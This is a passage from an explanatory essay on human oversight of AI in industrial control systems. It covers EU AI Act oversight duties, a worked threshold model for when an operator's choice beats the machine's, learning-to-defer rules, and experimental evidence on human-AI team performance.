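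Annex III covers only some infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Within these areas, an AI system counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A program used only to improve performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

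A blast furnace or an etching machine is therefore not on the Annex III list, though product-safety law may cover parts of it. A program that recommends switching plans for a European power grid is harder to classify. Its developers could call it an optimisation tool, but a regulator would have to consider what a bad plan could do. Keeping an operator in charge would not settle the question, because human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

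Guidance for industrial control systems is more practical but not binding. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a process needs it, set up governance and testing, and maintain human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Technical standards can make such requests more specific. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard with an emphasis on defining the conditions a system can handle, detecting when it leaves them, and switching to a safe fallback.

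### Oversight that exists only on paper

A company could formally meet an oversight duty by assigning an operator to a screen and adding a stop button. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that rules often list overseers' duties without addressing whether overseers can realistically perform them. They add that using automation may weaken the skills an overseer needs. In the life-support experiment, however, only manual control skills declined, so the harm may depend on which task the machine takes over.

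One reply is that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. Designers must make effective oversight possible and enable overseers to guard against automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving an operator only five seconds to veto a proposal would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. But neither article specifies how many bad proposals an operator must catch, so regulators may find it easier to check training records than whether oversight works.

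The 2026 amendment also relaxed a related duty. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the law now states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The European Parliament and Council argued that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would make compliance more burdensome. This concern is reasonable for a small office using a chatbot, but less so for a control room.

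To improve oversight, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate pauses at important decisions and displays that help people regain their understanding of a situation. They also recommend that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and let them practise the skills that automation would otherwise replace. Their position paper does not test this set of measures in a plant.

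A plant could test how well its operators catch unsafe proposals by mixing some in with good ones on a training simulator. It would record how many of each kind the operators refused and how both numbers changed after months of use. Some of the unsafe proposals should come with false sensor readings, because an operator who does well with accurate readings may still approve a dangerous action when the readings are wrong.

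## When human selection improves the outcome

One reason to involve an operator is to catch dangerous proposals. Most proposals are safe, though, and among these the operator helps only by picking better options than the machine would have, often enough to make up for the time spent choosing. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, can show how often the operator must do so.

### How often the person must be right

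Suppose a machine lists several candidate actions. The best is worth 60 units and the others are worth 48 on average. A machine that finds the best one two times in three earns an average of

(2/3 × 60) + (1/3 × 48) = 56

A person choosing from the same list must pick the best option more than two-thirds of the time to do better. If choosing also costs one unit, in wages or in output lost during the delay, the person's choices must average more than 57 before that cost is subtracted. This requires picking the best option more than 75% of the time, because 48 + 0.75 × 12 = 57.

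Let *m* be the machine's hit rate, *h* the person's, *c* the cost of choosing and Δ the gap in value between the best option and the others. Human selection pays when 48 + *h*Δ − *c* is greater than 48 + *m*Δ, which simplifies to

*h* > *m* + *c*/Δ

In the example, a person must be right 2/3 + 1/12 = 75% of the time to break even. If the best option were worth only 51, the gap would be 3 and the cost would add 33 percentage points instead of 8, so even a person who was always right would only break even.

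The model assumes that the person's mistakes are as bad as the machine's. If the person avoids the worst options, so that their misses average 51 instead of 48, the hit rate they need falls from 75% to 67%. Rare disasters caused by the machine can lower it further. If one machine choice in 100 causes 300 units of damage, the machine's average falls to 53, and a person who never makes that mistake needs a hit rate of only 50%.

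### Giving the person only the unusual cases

A person who is worse than the machine overall can still improve the result under hybrid control. Suppose one case in five is unusual. The machine is right in 80% of ordinary cases and 30% of unusual ones, while the person is right in 60% of both. The table shows the number of correct choices in 100 cases.

| Who chooses | 80 ordinary cases | 20 unusual cases | Total |
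|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in every case | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Person in every case | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Person in all the unusual cases | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Person in half of the unusual cases | 64 | 9 | 73 |

The last row applies when the system recognises only half of the unusual cases, leaves the rest to the machine, and never passes an ordinary case to the person. Each unusual case passed to the person adds 0.3 correct choices on average, and each ordinary one subtracts 0.2, so passing cases helps only if more than 40% of them are unusual. For example, passing 15 ordinary cases cancels the benefit of passing ten unusual ones.

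Computer scientists call the design of such rules "learning to defer". Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best rule for classification when all mistakes are equally bad. The system should pass case **x** to the person at time *t* if

*P<sub>t</sub>*(person is right | **x**) ≥ *P*(machine is right | **x**)

If the person's time has a cost, the right side also needs the term *c*/Δ.

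The rule needs estimates of both probabilities. Older methods, dating back to Chow (1957), let a machine decline a case without accounting for who would handle it next. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), simple rules based on the machine's score can fail when the expert is specialised or the cases differ from the training data. A low score may reflect the machine's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the person would do better. The machine may also give a high score to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar kind of case.

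In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether people or an AI classifier should decide when to pass a task to the other. In the study, 449 people labeled 100 images, choosing from ten labels for each. Some could pass an image to the classifier without seeing its answer. In another arrangement, the classifier passed an image to a person when its score was below 71.7%, the accuracy of an average person.

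| Who decided | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, with every image going to whoever was right | 89.9% |

People chose poorly which images to pass to the AI because they did not know which ones they would get wrong. Among images that most people found hard, difficulty did not affect how often people passed them. In a second experiment, the researchers automatically passed every image a person was less than fully certain about. This raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, but only to about the level of the AI alone.

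The 87% comes from pairs that the researchers assembled afterwards. The people in those pairs had labelled all 100 images, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well if they had seen only the hard ones. The classifier's confidence scores were also unusually reliable, averaging 76.9% on a set of images where it was right 77% of the time. A plant controller handling a new raw material may not have such a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

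People do not necessarily have an advantage in unusual cases either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even in cases unlike the AI's training data. A plant would therefore have to measure the person's advantage, which the example puts at 60% to 30%.

### The average result across experiments

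*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of −0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation below what it was compared with.

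| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The split in the last two rows matters most for human-selected control, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. Their final say usually improved the result when they were better than the AI and usually harmed it when they were worse.

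Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to follow advice. They illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The result for birds shows why comparing overall hit rates can mislead. Together, people and the AI reached 90% because people kept many of their own correct answers and used the AI to correct some of their wrong ones. In the threshold formula, *h* must therefore be the person's hit rate when they can see the machine's proposals, which can be higher or lower than their hit rate alone.

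Tasks in which people chose from fixed options averaged −0.27, while creative tasks such as writing averaged +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Human-selected control is also a choice from fixed options, but the negative result may not apply to it, because in typical decision tasks, such as classifying images, one answer does not affect the next case. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to support firm conclusions about hybrid control. They averaged +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

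Many experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including despite lower accuracy if they prevent rare but very serious errors. In a refinery, preventing such errors could matter more than average accuracy. Results varied so much between experiments that their average is a poor forecast for any particular plant.

The average loss may have shrunk in later studies. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction for experiments from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis*, an update by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), still found a loss. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations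 did worse than the better of the person or the AI, by 0.35. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20, which was still significant.

In the update, dividing the work was linked to better results, including when compared with the stronger partner working alone. This fits the hybrid example, but Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

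### Five conditions that favour a person's choice

The model helps explain when a person's choice should pay. The evidence for its conditions is uneven.

| Condition | Effect in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows or notices something the machine misses | Raises *h* in the cases where *m* is low | Tested in an inventory game |
| The machine's score omits part of the goal | Lowers *m*, judged by the full goal | Argued |
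| The list contains good and distinct options | Keeps the best option available and Δ large | Tested mostly with simulated choosers |
| There is time to judge | Raises *h* and keeps *c* low | Argued, with related evidence on fatigue |
| Feedback lets the person learn | Raises *h* over time | Correlations between studies |

**Knowledge the machine lacks.** The inventory game is closer to a control task than most experiments in the meta-analysis, because each decision affects the next. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom managed the stock of a product. Each period, they ordered stock without knowing the coming demand. Unsold stock cost money to keep, and some orders never arrived. A standard formula produced a suggested order, which a language model revised in some arrangements.

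| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Same, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |

In a study by Baek and colleagues, people with the final say on a language model's proposals scored about 10% higher than the better of two other arrangements, the model alone and people with only the formula. They ordered more when lost shipments had skewed the model's proposals, reacted to sudden changes in demand, and allowed for the seasons. People who could only give occasional guidance did no better than the model alone.

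This is good evidence of complementarity, but the "people alone" in the comparison had the formula's advice, and the program used a type of language model that has since improved a great deal. The benefit also depended on the product. In the one case where the model was already strong, the estimated average benefit was slightly negative when the researchers compared each player with the better of that player's likely solo score and the model's score.

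An average also doesn't show who benefits. If weak players copy the machine and strong ones ignore it, the group's average can exceed both the average solo score and the machine's average, even though nobody beats the better of their own solo score and the machine's. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of scores. For example, if the better of the two solo scores is 0.5 or less for 70% of people, but only 40% score that low with advice, then at least 30% must have gained. Their estimates of this minimum ranged from 30% to 60% across the three products. However, with roughly 23 players in each group, a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points can easily arise by chance, so the lowest estimate is weak evidence.

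The players mostly saw the same clues as the model but made different mistakes, which is enough for a gain. If a machine is right 70% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of cases. If the person is right only when the machine is too, that figure is only 70%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) likewise ties the gain to how much the two sets of errors overlap and how reliably each party's confidence indicates that it is right.

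Reaching the 88% would require always knowing which of the two to believe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People gained more from the AIs whose confidence was more informative. A large study of medical diagnoses avoided the problem of choosing by combining answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of people and AI systems did best because their different errors cancelled out. That supports pooling several judgements, which differs from letting one operator choose.

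Human selection can improve the outcome when the score leaves out part of the goal. Suppose a machine finds the highest-scoring option two times in three, but in a quarter of those cases another option is better once equipment wear is counted. Its hit rate for the full goal is then about 50%, and the person's threshold with a cost of one unit falls from 75% to about 58%. The C-2U team gave this kind of reason for using an operator but did not test it. A fair test would have to measure the omitted part of the goal, and once engineers can measure it, they can often add it to the score, which removes the person's advantage.

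**Good and distinct options.** A list of near-copies leaves Δ close to zero, so even a good judge cannot improve the outcome enough to justify having them choose. The skill a person needs also depends on measurement noise, which lowered the required level from 75% to 25% in simulations by Savage and del Rio Chanona. In the wildfire game, real people choosing from restricted lists did slightly better than the agent, which suggests that removing poor options can bring beginners above the threshold.

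**Time to judge.** Rushing lowers the person's hit rate, but waiting worsens control if the plant runs on a poor setting in the meantime. No experiment described so far varied how long people had to choose among a machine's proposals and measured the resulting control. The evidence is better that a person's reliability can change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms read correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An operator with the same hit rates would be above the 75% threshold in the early morning and below it by late morning.

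Mou and colleagues trained a rule that decides when to pass a case to a human expert, taking into account the expert's recent results. On three classification tasks, it outperformed rules that assume the expert's skill is constant, although the experts were simulated. The rule learns about the expert only from the cases it passes on. If it stopped passing cases to a tired operator, it would have no new results to show that the operator had recovered, so a plant would need to keep sending the operator a few cases.

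*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the correct answers. The researchers reanalysed the results using the better of the person or the AI alone as the baseline.

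| Experiments | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether the advice was right. But both positive estimates are compatible with no gain, and none of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Researchers working on control tasks have started to study what operators understand about their aids. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found a benefit from telling people where an AI is weak.

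Control also gives poorer feedback than labelling. An operator who refuses a proposal normally sees only what the chosen action did, whereas someone who mislabels an image can see the correct label. Choosing after the actions have been executed avoids part of this problem. Delay makes the problem worse in slow processes such as JFE's blast furnace, where other changes happen before an action has its full effect.

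### When a worse choice now pays later

The threshold model scores each decision separately, so it counts any choice below the best immediate value as a miss. In a sequence of decisions, such a choice can be right because it reveals information that is useful for later ones.

Suppose a plant has a familiar setting worth 56 units a day and an untried one that is equally likely to be worth 64 or 44. The untried setting averages 54, so it is the worse choice for a single day. Over ten days, staying with the familiar setting earns 560. If the operator tries the new one on the first day and then keeps whichever is better, the expected total is

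54 + 9 × (½ × 64 + ½ × 56) = 594

The trial loses two units on the first day and gains an average of four on every later day, so it is worthwhile even if only one day remains afterwards. This calculation assumes that one trial reveals the setting's true value and that a failed trial does no lasting damage.

An operator who picks the untried setting would lower their hit rate in the one-step model but improve the plant's results. Conversely, an operator who vetoes a machine's exploratory proposals, as engineers may be tempted to do in plasma etching, can look skilful from day to day while slowing the search.

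Bayesian optimisation can explore as well as exploit, but a person has an advantage when they suspect something that the model does not represent. For example, the C-2U operator noticed the plasma's energy rising, and the team changed its goal. This advantage remains untested, because none of the trials on plasmas, plants or grids scored people's exploratory choices by what those choices later revealed.

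To measure such effects, researchers have to compare whole sequences of choices. In a common experiment on advice, people give an answer, see the machine's answer and can then revise their own. Baek and colleagues point out that this design does not work when earlier choices change later states, so they compared different people's total profits over the game.

### How the threshold moves

A person's hit rate can change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects of an aid, and two of them, the first response and the later adjustment, can have opposite signs. Suppose operators start with a hit rate of 70% and reach 80% once they have learned the program's weaknesses. A plant with a threshold of 75% would reject this arrangement after a short trial, even though it works once the operators have learned. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before such operators use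 the aid for actual decisions.

If operators' hit rate starts at 80% and later slips to 70%, the arrangement would pass a short trial and then do harm. The decline could come from operators accepting too much advice or from ignoring good advice out of annoyance. These causes need different remedies, and the hit rate alone does not distinguish them, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users. They also suggest offering advice only on decisions where people are most likely to find it useful.

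As programs improve, a person tends to need higher accuracy to improve on their choices. If the best option is worth 60, the others are worth 48, and having a person choose reduces the net outcome by one unit, the person must be right more than 75% of the time when the machine is right two times in three, 88% when it is right 80% of the time, and 98% when it is right 90% of the time. Above about 92%, even a person who always chose the best option would not make up for the lost unit. A better program may also remove the poor candidates from its list. If the other options rise from 48 to 56 while the best stays at 60, the gap shrinks from 12 to 4, and the lost unit adds 25 percentage points to the accuracy the person needs instead of 8.

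Whether human selection still helps depends largely on which cases the machine gets better at. If the program in the hybrid example improved from 80% to 95% on ordinary cases, automatic control would be right 82% of the time and the hybrid 88%, so the person would still add six points. If the program improved from 30% to 52% on unusual cases instead, the person's remaining advantage there would no longer outweigh the burden of choosing. The same reasoning applies to a handover between phases, as in the V-shaped cost curve for plasma etching.

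*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. In such a design, the person would see fewer and harder cases as the AI improved. With fewer cases, they would get less practice and feedback, so their hit rate could fall while the threshold it must exceed rises. The threshold can drop again when new raw material or worn equipment makes the AI less accurate, and a person with little practice may then have to take over many more decisions.
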